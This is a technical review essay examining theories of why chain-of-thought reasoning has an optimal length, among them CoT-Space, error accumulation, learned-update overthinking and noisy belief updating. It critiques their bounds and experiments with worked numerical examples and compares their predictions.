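In *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) evaluated one bound of this family, Wang and Mao's, on ResNet-18, an image-recognition network. As they reduced the number of examples in each training batch, the gap between training error and test error narrowed, but the bound rose. They traced the mismatch to the part of the bound that adds up contributions from every training step. Information complexity in CoT-Space is adapted from that same part.

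The noise also has a different role in CoT-Space. Wang and Mao add noise to the weights only as a proof device, then choose the noise scale that minimizes the bound. This gives the tightest guarantee but doesn't show how noisy training should be. CoT-Space treats the noise as a real property of the model's reasoning, so the minimum becomes a prediction about the best reasoning length.

A theory has to derive the error itself to show that a best length exists. *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026) derives it for a simplified linear model, in which a finite best depth appears only under some training conditions.

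### A second argument from the appendix

An alternative analysis by Gan and colleagues avoids some of these problems because it concerns the trained model rather than a single trace. It splits the model's expected loss on all questions into its loss on the training questions and the difference between these two losses.

For the training loss they prove a lower limit,

$$\text{training loss} \ge P(L < L^*) \cdot C_{\text{fail}},$$

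where $L^*$ is the number of steps that a question requires and $C_{\text{fail}}$ is the loss from failing. If 30% of the traces are too short and each failure costs 1, the training loss is at least 0.3. This is a better account of underfitting than the drift term. It also agrees with the proofs that a transformer needs a minimum number of written steps for some problems, although it takes the minimum as given and doesn't say how to find it.

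For the gap they give an upper limit,

$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{C_{\max}^2 \cdot \mathbb{E}[K] \cdot \log|\mathcal{A}|}{2n}},$$

where $C_{\max}$ is the largest possible loss, $K$ is the number of tokens in a trace and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of different tokens in the model's vocabulary. Suppose there are 10,000 training questions, the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens and the largest possible loss is 1. The limit is then 0.55 for traces of 500 tokens and 1.09 for traces of 2,000. Since no gap can exceed 1, the formula rules out nothing at the longer length.

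The two results also don't establish a trade-off. The lower limit shows that traces that are too short must do badly, but the upper limit shows only that long traces could generalize badly. The generalization gap could still be zero at every length.

The proof of the upper limit also wrongly assumes that a model can't have learned more information from its training questions than one of its traces can contain. Suppose a model has memorized the answers to 10,000 training questions and replies to each with a single token. Because its traces are so short, the formula limits its gap to about 0.02 with the numbers above, but the model would fail completely on new questions. Extreme overfitting is therefore possible with almost no reasoning, because the memorized material is in the weights.

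Gan and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They note that standard bounds assume independent data, whereas in reinforcement learning the model generates the traces it learns from. They call their use of the bounds a "conceptual proxy" and leave tighter bounds to future work. This position is reasonable for a first framework, but much weaker than their conclusion that a trade-off between underfitting and overfitting governs reasoning.

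### Four predictions

Gan and colleagues draw four predictions from the theory and test each by training models with reinforcement learning, then recording the length at which the models' responses settle.

| Prediction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harder tasks lead to longer traces | Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K and on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH | Length rose with difficulty |
| More capable models write shorter traces | Models of several sizes from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, on MATH | Larger models settled on shorter traces within each family |
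| The training algorithm doesn't affect the final length | Five algorithms: GRPO, PPO, DAPO, Reinforce++ and RLOO | Final lengths were similar |
| More noise leads to shorter traces | A measure called KL loss, used as a stand-in for noise | Length fell as KL loss rose |

The result for difficulty also held in three smaller Qwen2.5 models, so it is probably reliable. In the theory, a harder task has a more rugged loss surface, which means a larger $\beta$. Doubling the drift term in the toy formula moves the best length from about 20 steps to about 30. But a simpler explanation is that hard questions take more steps to solve, so one could have predicted this result without a theory of overfitting.

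The effect of model size also has a simple explanation, which is that large models can do more of the work between written tokens. Lee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed less than half as many tokens per question as the smaller Haiku. CoT-Space argues instead that capable models have greater thought dispersion, so they need more noise, and therefore shorter traces, to avoid overfitting. But dispersion appears only inside a logarithm, so its effect is small. In the toy formula, a tenfold increase in dispersion shortens the best trace from 19.6 steps to 18.5.

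The loss function used in training could also contribute to both results. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that GRPO divides each response's contribution to the loss by the response's length. Each token in a 100-token wrong answer receives a hundredth of the penalty, while each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer receives a thousandth. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and it favors short correct answers over long ones. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about the direction of the effect by a different argument. Since small models and hard questions produce more wrong answers, dividing by length could lengthen their traces even if the extra length had no benefit.

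### Does the algorithm matter?

The third prediction is the most distinctive because it implies that the final length depends only on the task and the model. The agreement between five algorithms is evidence for it, but some of the five may share a bias toward certain lengths. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that several popular open-source versions of PPO also divide by response length, although PPO's mathematical definition does not. DAPO averages over tokens differently, so a shared bias can't explain all of the agreement.

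Other algorithms do lead to different lengths. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared GSPO, an algorithm that tends to shorten responses, with LUSPO, a modified version that multiplies each response's contribution by its length. The comparison used the same number of training steps for both.

| Model | GSPO: tokens | GSPO: accuracy | LUSPO: tokens | LUSPO: accuracy |
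|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 | 37.3% | 3,940 | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 | 68.0% | 11,014 | 80.0% |

The accuracies are averages over four mathematics tests for the first model and two for the second. A change to the loss function made responses at least 50% longer. These longer responses were also more accurate, so GSPO had not brought either model to its best length.

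Gan and colleagues could answer that these models' response lengths had not yet settled and would have ended up similar with more training. But their own models may not have settled either, since they trained for at most 50 steps. Liu, Chen and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses kept growing throughout its much longer training. Most of the CoT-Space models were also limited to 2,048 tokens per response (the Qwen3 models to about 8,200), so they could not write the very long traces in which researchers usually look for overthinking.

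The test of noise is harder to interpret. KL loss usually measures how far a model's token probabilities have moved from those of the model before training. A model can move far from its starting point and still reason very consistently. If training changes trace length, that change can add to the KL loss, so trace length and KL loss could be correlated regardless of the amount of noise.

### The settled length and the missing gap

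All four tests measure the length that training produces. Gan and colleagues call this the optimal length, but it can differ from the most accurate length. Nohara and colleagues trained the same starting models with penalties of various strengths for long responses. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged more than 12,000 tokens and 19.5% accuracy without a penalty, and about 6,600 tokens and 24.7% accuracy with the best penalty. Choosing the best of several settings exaggerates the gain a little, and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B was as accurate without a penalty as with the best one. Still, the 4B results show that ordinary reinforcement learning can settle well above the most accurate length, and the GSPO results show that it can also settle well below it.

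The main gap in the experiments is that they do not measure overfitting. Gan and colleagues do not compare accuracy on training questions with accuracy on new ones, either in the main experiments or in the appendices. In the appendices, they repeat the difficulty test on smaller models and suggest how the framework might explain other phenomena, such as hallucination and sensitivity to small changes in a prompt.

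Their training runs were also probably too short to cause much overfitting. With 128 questions per step, 50 steps cover 6,400 questions, and the standard MATH training set has 7,500, so a model trained on the whole set would see hardly any question twice. The runs on single difficulty levels drew on fewer questions and may have repeated them.

Nohara and colleagues trained a family of models that differ mainly in how much they write, which is most of what a proper test requires. The test would give each model its training questions and a fresh set of equal difficulty. If long reasoning is overfitting, accuracy on the training questions should stay level or improve as traces get longer, while accuracy on the fresh ones falls. If accuracy falls equally on both, the extra reasoning does harm for some other reason. CoT-Space also implies that the best length should increase with the number of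 training questions, because information complexity shrinks as $n$ grows. In the toy formula, quadrupling the number of questions would raise the best length from about 20 steps to about 30. An effect of that size should be easy to detect, but none of the four tests varies the number of questions.

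## Other explanations of an optimal reasoning length

Accuracy can peak at some reasoning length without any overfitting. Several theories explain such a peak by errors that accumulate along a trace, but they differ from CoT-Space and from one another on where the errors come from. The source matters for the analogy because it determines whether more samples or more training data would remove the errors.

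### More steps, more chances to fail

Suppose a model has to add 25 numbers. It can add two at a time, which takes 24 easy steps, or several at a time, which takes fewer but harder steps. *When More is Less* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) derives an optimal number of steps from this trade-off.

In their theory, a trace of $N$ steps succeeds only if every step does. At each step the model has to write down the right subproblem, which goes wrong with probability $\sigma$, and then solve it, which goes wrong with probability $E$. Apart from a constant factor, accuracy is

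$$A(N) = \big[(1-E)(1-\sigma)\big]^N.$$

In the simplest version, $E = T/(NM)$, where $T$ is the number of operations needed to answer the question and $M$ is the model's capability, roughly the largest number of operations it can do in one step. Splitting the work into more steps makes each step easier but adds steps that can fail. The table shows the result when $T/M$ is 0.5.

| Steps | Accuracy if σ = 0.01 | Accuracy if σ = 0 |
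|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 56.3% | 58.6% |
| 32 | 43.8% | 60.4% |

The last column shows that splitting the arithmetic never hurts by itself. As the number of steps grows, the chance of solving every subproblem rises towards $e^{-T/M}$, which is 60.7% here. The decline comes entirely from $\sigma$, because each step adds another chance of writing down the wrong subproblem.

The exact best length involves a special function called Lambert's W, but when $\sigma$ is small it is close to

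$$N^* \approx \frac{T}{M\sqrt{2\sigma}}.$$

Wu and colleagues assume that $\sigma$ rises in proportion to $T$, since a model is more likely to lose its place in a long problem. The best length then grows roughly as the square root of the difficulty. Doubling the length of the problem in the table would raise the best number of steps from 4 to 6. Doubling the model's capability instead would lower it from 4 to 2, because a model that can take larger steps gains less from splitting them.

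Greater capability could also have the opposite effect and raise the optimal number of steps, because a model that loses its place less often has a lower $\sigma$. Cutting $\sigma$ from 0.01 to 0.001 would raise the optimal number from 4 to about 12. Wu and colleagues treat $\sigma$ as independent of the model because they saw no clear relation between model size and this kind of error, but the models they compared differed only in their number of layers, which ranged from five to nine.

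Those models were versions of GPT-2 that Wu and colleagues trained to add single digits and keep only the last digit of each sum. A marker before the solution told the model how many additions to do per step. These are the results for problems with 24 additions:

| Steps | 5 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96% | 95% | 94% | 89% | 68% |

In tests of a six-layer model, accuracy also fell when the solutions had too few steps. Accuracy peaked at longer solutions for harder problems and at shorter ones for models with more layers. The experimenters set the step size, so a bad start can't explain why the long solutions failed more often. The tests are therefore better evidence that length itself hurts accuracy than most studies of natural traces.

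The numbers fit the formula only loosely, though. If every step in a solution is equally reliable, 96% accuracy over 5 steps means that each step succeeds 99.2% of the time, and 68% over 24 steps means 98.4%. The formula predicts that steps in the longer solution should be more reliable, because they are easier. Each test had about 100 questions, so chance may explain part of the difference, but steps may also become less reliable as a solution gets longer.

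Wu and colleagues then trained one model equally on solutions of all five lengths and rewarded it for correct answers. It shifted towards the five-step solutions within 40 steps of reinforcement learning. In another test, a six-layer model trained only on solutions of the best length beat a nine-layer model trained on a mixture. Both results are useful for training, but they follow from some lengths working better, whatever the reason.

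The evidence from ordinary language models is weaker. Wu and colleagues sampled 60 solutions to each of 30 hard MATH problems, using worked examples of varying detail to vary the length. The most accurate length fell from 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 4 for the 72-billion-parameter one. When they found the best length for each question separately, harder questions tended to have longer best lengths, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.57 across five models. But when a model solves an easy question almost every time, several lengths will tie for the best score. If the analysis counted the shortest of these as the best, easy questions would seem to need fewer steps than they do.

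The formula also does not allow for error correction. Wu and colleagues treat checking and backtracking as further ways of dividing up a problem, but a check can also let a model recover from a failed step. The theory therefore fits fixed procedures better than reasoning models, which often find and correct their mistakes.

Error accumulation has little to do with overfitting, since the formula includes neither training data nor any difference between questions seen in training and new ones. It is related to variance, though. If the slips are random, a model that is right 44% of the time will spread its wrong answers over the other nine digits, and a majority vote among a few dozen runs will almost always be right. A vote won't help if the model always makes the same slip.

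Wu and colleagues did improve on an ordinary majority vote for 100 GPQA questions when they grouped the answers by trace length and counted only the three groups whose answers agreed most. The gain may come from selecting answers the model gives consistently, rather than from length.

### Two variations on this trade-off

Steps do become less reliable along the trace in the theory behind *The Deterministic Horizon*. It explains this by the attention mechanism, which has to retrieve the current state of a puzzle from an ever longer text. If the error rate at step $i$ is $\epsilon_0 + ci$, the chance of $m$ steps without an error is at most

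$$\exp\left(-\epsilon_0 m - \frac{c\,m(m+1)}{2}\right).$$

With values fitted to GPT-4o's results on permutation puzzles ($\epsilon_0 = 0.02$ and $c = 0.001$), this gives an accuracy of 77% at 10 steps and 34% at 30, close to the model's actual accuracy. Across twelve models, accuracy fell below 50% at between 19 and 31 steps. But these are the steps a puzzle requires, so the decline shows that longer puzzles are harder, not that extra reasoning lowers accuracy. Telling the models exactly how many moves to make raised their accuracy by only 3.6 to 6.9 points. It is also uncertain whether the spreading of attention causes the decline, as the theory proposes, because the measured spreading accounts for only about a tenth of the required growth in errors.

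Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, describe reasoning as a series of multiple-choice decisions. They argue that the error in choosing among $m$ options scales as

$$m^{2/d} D^{-1/d},$$

where $D$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the number of dimensions the model needs to represent its input. Suppose a question has 4,096 possible answers and $d$ is 4. The table adds up the errors of the separate decisions, leaving out the factor that depends on $D$.

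| Decisions | Options at each | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 64 |
| 2 | 64 | 16 |
| 4 | 8 | 11.3 |
| 6 | 4 | 12 |
| 12 | 2 | 17 |

The best number of decisions is $(2/d)\ln N$, which is about 4 in this example, where $N$ is now the number of possible answers. More training data would lower every error in the table by the same proportion, so the best length would not change. By contrast, if long reasoning were a form of overfitting, more data should make longer reasoning safer.

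Small transformers trained on artificial tasks behaved broadly as the theory predicts. Nadgir and colleagues also varied the prompts for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3 and usually found the lowest error at an intermediate length. However, they say these experiments don't definitively prove that a best length exists. Like CoT-Space, the theory minimizes an upper limit on the error rather than the error itself.

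### Correct answers to the wrong questions

A mistake can also change what the model does next. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats a trace as a series of questions that the model answers in turn. A "chain rule" produces each new question from the original question and the earlier questions and answers.

Their example is a model that has learned to multiply single digits, multiply by 10 and add, but has never encountered a problem like 7 × 26. The chain rule breaks the problem into four questions the model can answer. The last column shows what would happen if the model got the first one wrong.

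| Step | Correct trace | Trace with one slip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 × 2 = 14 | 7 × 2 = 15 |
| 2 | 10 × 14 = 140 | 10 × 15 = 150 |
| 3 | 7 × 6 = 42 | 7 × 6 = 42 |
| 4 | 140 + 42 = 182 | 150 + 42 = 192 |

After the slip, the model makes no further arithmetic mistakes. Its final answer is wrong because it computed 150 + 42 instead of 140 + 42.

Zhang and colleagues separate these two sources of error. Let $f$ stand for the model's answers and $g$ for the correct ones. Let $Q_g$ be the final question when every earlier answer is correct, and $Q_f$ the final question that the model reaches through its own answers. If $\ell$ measures the distance between two answers, then on average

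$$\ell\big(f(Q_f), g(Q_g)\big) \le \underbrace{\ell\big(f(Q_f), f(Q_g)\big)}_{\text{trajectory mismatch}} + \underbrace{\ell\big(f(Q_g), g(Q_g)\big)}_{\text{oracle trajectory}}.$$

The oracle-trajectory risk is the error the model would make on the final question if all the earlier steps were correct. In the table, the model would answer 140 + 42 correctly, so this risk is 0 and the mismatch is 192 − 182 = 10. If the model had done the first three steps correctly and then written 140 + 42 = 172, the mismatch would be 0 and the oracle-trajectory risk would be 10.

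This split shows how reasoning can help or hurt. A trace can turn an unfamiliar question into familiar ones, which lowers the oracle-trajectory risk, but the model may never reach those familiar questions.

How much the mismatch can grow depends on two numbers. If two questions differ by some distance, the model's answers to them differ by at most $\phi$ times that distance. If the earlier questions and answers in two traces differ, the next questions differ by at most $\delta$ times the largest of those differences. In the simplest case, where $\phi$ is at least 1 or $\delta$ is at most 1, the limit on the mismatch after $K$ steps is proportional to

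$$1 + \phi\delta + (\phi\delta)^2 + \dots + (\phi\delta)^{K-2}.$$

| Value of φδ | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Bounded |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 19 | Linear |
| 1.5 | 8.1 | 75 | 4,432 | Exponential |

When $\phi$ is below 1 and $\delta$ is above 1, the growth can be exponential even if their product is below 1. An error can then pass directly from one question to the next without the model's answers dampening it.

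These are worst cases. Zhang and colleagues prove that some models and chain rules reach the limit, but most traces could stay far below it. In the 7 × 26 example, an error of 1 in the first step grows to 10, while the same error in the third step changes the final answer by only 1. Zhang and colleagues also prove that if the model, the chain rule or the loss is unstable, the mismatch can be as large as the loss allows, even when each of the model's answers is almost exactly right.

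The theory allows for an optimal reasoning length but doesn't derive one. Accuracy would peak if extra steps at first made the questions more familiar, while the mismatch kept growing. If errors stay bounded, there may be no peak. Zhang and colleagues support the theory with proofs rather than experiments, but the mechanism fits ARBOR's finding that wrong answers in the 24 Game often depended on an unsupported earlier result.

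The most useful idea for the overfitting analogy is that a trace generates new test cases, because at every step the model faces a new question that may or may not resemble its training questions. These new questions are the counterpart to unseen data that a single trace seemed to lack. A model that has memorized its training questions too closely could fail on the new ones, but so could a model that underfits or one whose training left out the relevant questions, so a wrong trajectory isn't evidence of overfitting.

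Zhang and colleagues also assume that the model always gives the same answer to the same question. Every run would then make the same mistake, so the error would count as bias across repeated answers. They expect random sampling to leave the basic picture unchanged. That may be true of the benefits and harms of reasoning, but sampling matters for the analogy with underfitting and overfitting, because a mistake that occurs in only one run out of ten is mostly variance.

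### Repeating an imperfect update

Limited training data is a direct part of the explanation in *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, by Kaito Takanami and Cengiz Pehlevan. Their model has to find a hidden list of weights, $w$, from examples in its prompt. Each example gives some input numbers and the output that the weights produce from them. During training, the model learns one update that moves an estimate of the weights closer to their true values. When it reasons, it repeats this update, writing down each new estimate and using it in the next step.

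After $t$ steps, the remaining error is

$$w - \hat{w}_t = \left(I - \tfrac{1}{\alpha} A S\right)^t w.$$

Here $\hat{w}_t$ is the estimate, $A$ is the update learned in training, $S$ describes the inputs in the prompt, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\alpha$ is the number of examples in the prompt divided by the number of weights. Each step multiplies the error by the same matrix. If that matrix shrinks the error in every direction, more reasoning helps. But an update learned from too few tasks can be slightly wrong in some directions and make the error there grow.

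Suppose the error has two components, which start at 1.0 and 0.1. Each step multiplies the first by 0.5 and the second by −1.1, so the second overshoots zero every time and ends up slightly farther away on the other side.

| Steps | Large component, squared | Small component, squared | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.010 | 1.010 |
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.015 | 0.077 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.021 | 0.025 |
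| 6 | 0.000 | 0.031 | 0.032 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 20 | 0.000 | 0.453 | 0.453 |

For the first four steps, the large component improves more than the small one worsens, so the total error falls. After that, the large component has little left to improve, and the total error rises. By step 25, the estimate is worse than it was before any reasoning.

Takanami and Pehlevan calculate when this happens in very large problems. They define task diversity, $\tau$, as the number of training tasks divided by the number of weights. Repeated updates eventually do harm if $\tau$ is below a critical value $\tau_c$. The results below assume more training tasks than weights.

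| Task diversity | Examples in the prompt | Effect of more reasoning steps |
|---|---|---|
| Below $\tau_c$ | Any number | Error may fall at first but eventually grows (overthinking) |
| Equal to $\tau_c$ | More than the weights | Error falls slowly, as a power of the number of steps |
| Above $\tau_c$ | More than the weights | Error falls exponentially to zero |
| Above $\tau_c$ | Fewer than the weights | Error levels off above zero (saturation) |

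If the training examples contain no noise and each prompt has more examples than there are weights, their formula for the critical value reduces to

$$\tau_c = 1 + \frac{\alpha + 3}{\alpha(\alpha - 1)}.$$

With 50 weights and 100 examples per prompt, $\alpha$ is 2 and $\tau_c$ is 3.5, so the model needs more than 175 training tasks. With 200 examples per prompt, about 80 tasks are enough.

More examples can lead to overthinking. With 25 examples for 50 weights, the critical value $\tau_c$ is 6, but with 45 examples it is 38. A model trained on 350 such tasks has a $\tau$ of 7, so it would level off with 25 examples and overthink with 45. Without noise, $\tau_c$ is highest when there are as many examples as weights, which resembles the peak in double descent.

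Below the critical value, the best number of steps grows as $1/(\tau_c - \tau)$ when $\tau$ is close to $\tau_c$, so halving the distance to the critical value doubles the best length. Above the critical value there is no best length, and further steps keep helping or at least do no harm. The calculation relies on a condition that Takanami and Pehlevan have not proved, but it agrees closely with their simulations. They also trained two more flexible attention models on problems with 50 weights. Both overthought when they had few training tasks and improved or leveled off when they had many, though one improved more gradually than the theory predicts.

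This mechanism is the closest to overfitting. The test tasks come from the same source as the training tasks, so the harm comes from having too few training tasks, and more of them would remove it. But the model overfits during training, when it learns a faulty update. The reasoning trace only amplifies that fault and does not itself overfit.

Sampling more answers wouldn't help either, because the update is the same in every run and so is the error. That error counts as bias when we average over repeated answers. If we instead average over models trained on different sets of tasks, at least part of it counts as variance, because each set leads to a different faulty update. This is a realistic version of the earlier example of models that always output 7 or always output 13.

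It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. Their reasoning steps are sentences, not successive estimates of the same list of numbers, and they don't repeat one fixed linear operation. The model in this theory is also trained on a single update, which it then has to repeat many times. Reinforcement learning trains reasoning models on whole traces and could teach them to stop or change course before an error grows.

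### Noisy changes of belief

*When More Reasoning is Actually Less* (University of Illinois, 2025) equates under-reasoning with high bias and over-reasoning with high variance. This claim comes from *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which describes reasoning as a series of noisy corrections to a belief.

Let $y$ be the correct answer and $m_k$ the model's belief after step $k$, and treat both as single numbers. At each step the model obtains some evidence and moves its belief by a fraction $\gamma$ of it:

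$$m_k = m_{k-1} + \gamma\big[a(y - m_{k-1}) + \varepsilon_k\big].$$

The alignment $a$ measures how well the step addresses the remaining error. It is 1 for a perfectly chosen step, 0 for an irrelevant one and negative for a misleading one. The noise $\varepsilon_k$ has mean 0 and variance $s^2$.

Subtracting $y$ from both sides gives the error $e_k = m_k - y$. If $\gamma$ and $a$ stay the same and $\rho = 1 - \gamma a$, then

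$$e_k = \rho e_{k-1} + \gamma\varepsilon_k.$$

After $N$ steps, the starting error has shrunk to $\rho^N e_0$. It is the same in every run, so it is the bias. The noise differs between runs and produces the variance. The noise from the latest step contributes $\gamma^2 s^2$, the noise from the step before contributes $\gamma^2 s^2\rho^2$ because one correction has since shrunk it, and so on. Adding these contributions gives

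$$\text{expected squared error} = \underbrace{\rho^{2N}e_0^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\gamma^2 s^2\,\frac{1-\rho^{2N}}{1-\rho^2}}_{\text{variance}}.$$

Bias falls with length and variance rises, as the analogy with underfitting and overfitting requires. Jin and colleagues conclude that the total must be U-shaped, but this doesn't follow. Let $F = \gamma^2 s^2/(1-\rho^2)$, the level that the variance approaches. The total is then

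$$F + (e_0^2 - F)\rho^{2N},$$

which moves steadily towards $F$ without ever turning around. The proof assumes that the variance grows without limit, but each useful step also shrinks the noise left by earlier ones. Random variation in the alignment doesn't produce a U either if its average and spread stay the same throughout the trace.

A U-shaped curve can appear if something changes partway through the reasoning, as in the last column of the table, where the alignment drops to 0 after the third step. The table uses $\gamma = 0.5$, $a = 1$, $s^2 = 0.3$ and a starting error of 1.

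| Steps | Bias² | Variance | Total | Total if alignment drops to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.075 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.101 | 0.264 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.639 |

Once the steps no longer address the error, each one adds noise that later steps do not correct. This plausibly describes a model that keeps revising its answer after it can no longer improve it. The harm comes from the steps' lack of alignment with the error rather than from their lateness, so a model that gave such steps no weight could continue without increasing its error. If the alignment became negative, $\rho$ would exceed 1 and the bias would grow as well, much as the small component does in Takanami and Pehlevan's theory.

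Jin and colleagues gave models transcripts of chess, poker, dice games and blackjack, and the models had to work out the hidden special rules in each game. On one special chess rule, models without long reasoning were right 55% to 65% of the time, while the reasoning models were right less than 25% of the time. But the two groups differed in more than reasoning. For example, the study compared the full DeepSeek-V3 with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

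Two people classified the errors in the reasoning traces, and their results give little support to a trade-off over length. Stopping too early or too late accounted for 1% to 8% of the failures, depending on the model and the game. Between 79% and 95% were errors in solving a subproblem, which the theory represents as random noise. The most common was applying arithmetic to things like card suits and chess pieces. A model with this habit will make the same kind of mistake in many runs, so much of the variance in the theory may be bias.

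This theory doesn't describe overfitting, even with a change along the trace. Its bias and variance come from repeated attempts at one question, and it has no training data that the model could fit too closely. It does give a clear reason to expect averaging across runs to help, because the noise differs between them.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

All these theories are compatible with accuracy that rises and then falls, so another such curve would do little to decide between them. Varying the amount of training data would distinguish them better. Takanami and Pehlevan's theory predicts that the best length grows with the number of training tasks until the limit disappears, and CoT-Space also predicts growth. In the theory of Nadgir and colleagues, the best length stays the same. The error-accumulation and noisy-updating theories make no direct prediction about training data, although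 better training could make each step more reliable.

Taking more samples would separate random slips from errors that a model repeats every time. The mechanisms can also occur together. For example, a random slip might start a wrong line of reasoning that a faulty update then makes worse. A vote across samples would then remove only the errors that differ between runs.

| Mechanism | More samples per question | More training data | A stronger model |
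|---|---|---|---|
| Error accumulation | A vote helps if the slips differ between runs | No direct prediction | Shorter best length if it can take larger steps, longer if it loses its place less often |
| Growing errors from limited attention | A vote helps if the slips differ between runs | Little gain on long puzzles | More steps before accuracy falls below 50% |
| Multiple-choice decisions | A vote helps if the right answer is the most common one | Lower error, same best length | Shorter best length |
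| Wrong trajectory | No help if every run takes the same wrong turn | Lower error if the data cover the questions that arise in the trace | Smaller mismatch if its answers are more accurate and stable, no fixed prediction for length |
| Imperfect learned update | No help, because every run repeats the same update | Longer best length, then no limit | No separate prediction |
| Noisy belief updating | Averaging removes the variance but not the bias | No direct prediction | Lower error if its steps are less noisy or better aligned |

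## Bias and variance measured across repeated answers

If over-reasoning resembles overfitting, then when a model reasons for longer, the average of its answers should be closer to the right answer, but the individual answers should vary more. Researchers can check this by asking a model the same question many times and splitting its error into bias and variance. The formula is the same as in statistics, but the average is taken over repeated answers from one model instead of over models trained on different datasets.

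### One model instead of many trainings

The classical bias-variance decomposition averages over predictors trained on different data. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues instead average over repeated answers from one trained model. This moves some of the error from one term to the other.

Take again the training procedure that produces two kinds of model, with answers centered on 7 or on 13 when the truth is 10, and let each model's answers scatter around its own center with a variance of 1. Anyone who tests a single model finds a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 1. Averaged over trainings as well, the bias is 0 and the variance is 10. In general,

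average squared bias of a single model = classical bias² + variance between the models' centers.

Classical overfitting shows up as differences between models trained on different data, and researchers who test only one model count those differences as bias. Hägele and colleagues vary the worked examples in some prompts, so the model gets different data each time. This brings part of their average closer to the classical average across training sets.

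### Splitting the error on a question with four options

Answers such as "B" can't be averaged directly, so each answer becomes a list of four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest. The Brier score is the squared distance between this list and the list for the correct answer, so it is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one.

Let $p$ be the share of a model's answers that are right and $p_c$ the share on each wrong option $c$. The average list is simply these four shares, and the expected score splits into

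$$\underbrace{(1-p)^2 + \sum_{c} p_c^2}_{\text{bias}^2} \;+\; \underbrace{1 - p^2 - \sum_{c} p_c^2}_{\text{variance}} \;=\; 2(1-p).$$

The total error depends only on accuracy. Its split between bias and variance depends on how the wrong answers are spread over the options. Hägele and colleagues call variance divided by total error the error-incoherence. The last column below shows the result of a majority vote among very many answers.

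| Right | Wrong options | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90%, 0%, 0% | 1.62 | 0.18 | 0.1 | Wrong |
| 10% | 30%, 30%, 30% | 1.08 | 0.72 | 0.4 | Wrong |
| 40% | 60%, 0%, 0% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.4 | Wrong |
| 40% | 20%, 20%, 20% | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.6 | Right |
| 90% | 10%, 0%, 0% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 | Right |

The first two rows have the same accuracy, but in the first the model keeps choosing one wrong option, and in the second its answers are split among three. Voting fails in both cases. It finds the right answer only when that answer is the most common one, which high variance doesn't guarantee.

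The first and last rows have the same variance. Error-incoherence rises from 0.1 to 0.9 only because the bias has almost vanished, so the model in the last row is far better. A rise in error-incoherence therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has become worse or that its answers have become more scattered.

Hägele and colleagues mainly report a version based on log-loss, which penalizes a model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) works out what this version amounts to when each sample is a single choice:

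$$\text{error-incoherence} \approx \frac{\text{answers that differ from the model's most common answer}}{\text{answers that differ from the correct answer}},$$

with both counts added up over all questions. For the first row of the table this gives 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. When the most common answer is the correct one, the two counts are equal and the question's share is 1, however rarely the model gets it wrong. In this version, bias comes only from questions on which a majority vote would fail.

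### Error-incoherence and reasoning length

Hägele and colleagues asked whether future AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models in the summer of 2025 and presented the work at ICLR 2026. The tasks included GPQA's science questions, MMLU's general-knowledge questions, questions about AI safety, and SWE-bench, where a model must fix real software problems.

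On GPQA and MMLU, the 30 answers to each question came from ten sets of worked examples, with three answers generated for each set. In a check with o3-mini, the estimates averaged over all questions became stable at around 30 samples, though the estimates for a single question did not necessarily do so.

Error-incoherence rose with a question's average reasoning length in every setting. Among the Qwen3 models, its level and slope were almost the same at every size, even though the larger models were more accurate. Questions that lead to long reasoning are also harder, so difficulty could explain some of the rise. On GPQA, bias and variance both grew with length, and error-incoherence rose because variance grew faster.

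On the hardest MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models had less bias and less variance than smaller ones, but bias fell faster than variance, so error-incoherence stayed level or rose. Larger models may therefore make fewer errors on hard questions, but those errors may be more "incoherent". On easy questions, error-incoherence fell as model size increased.

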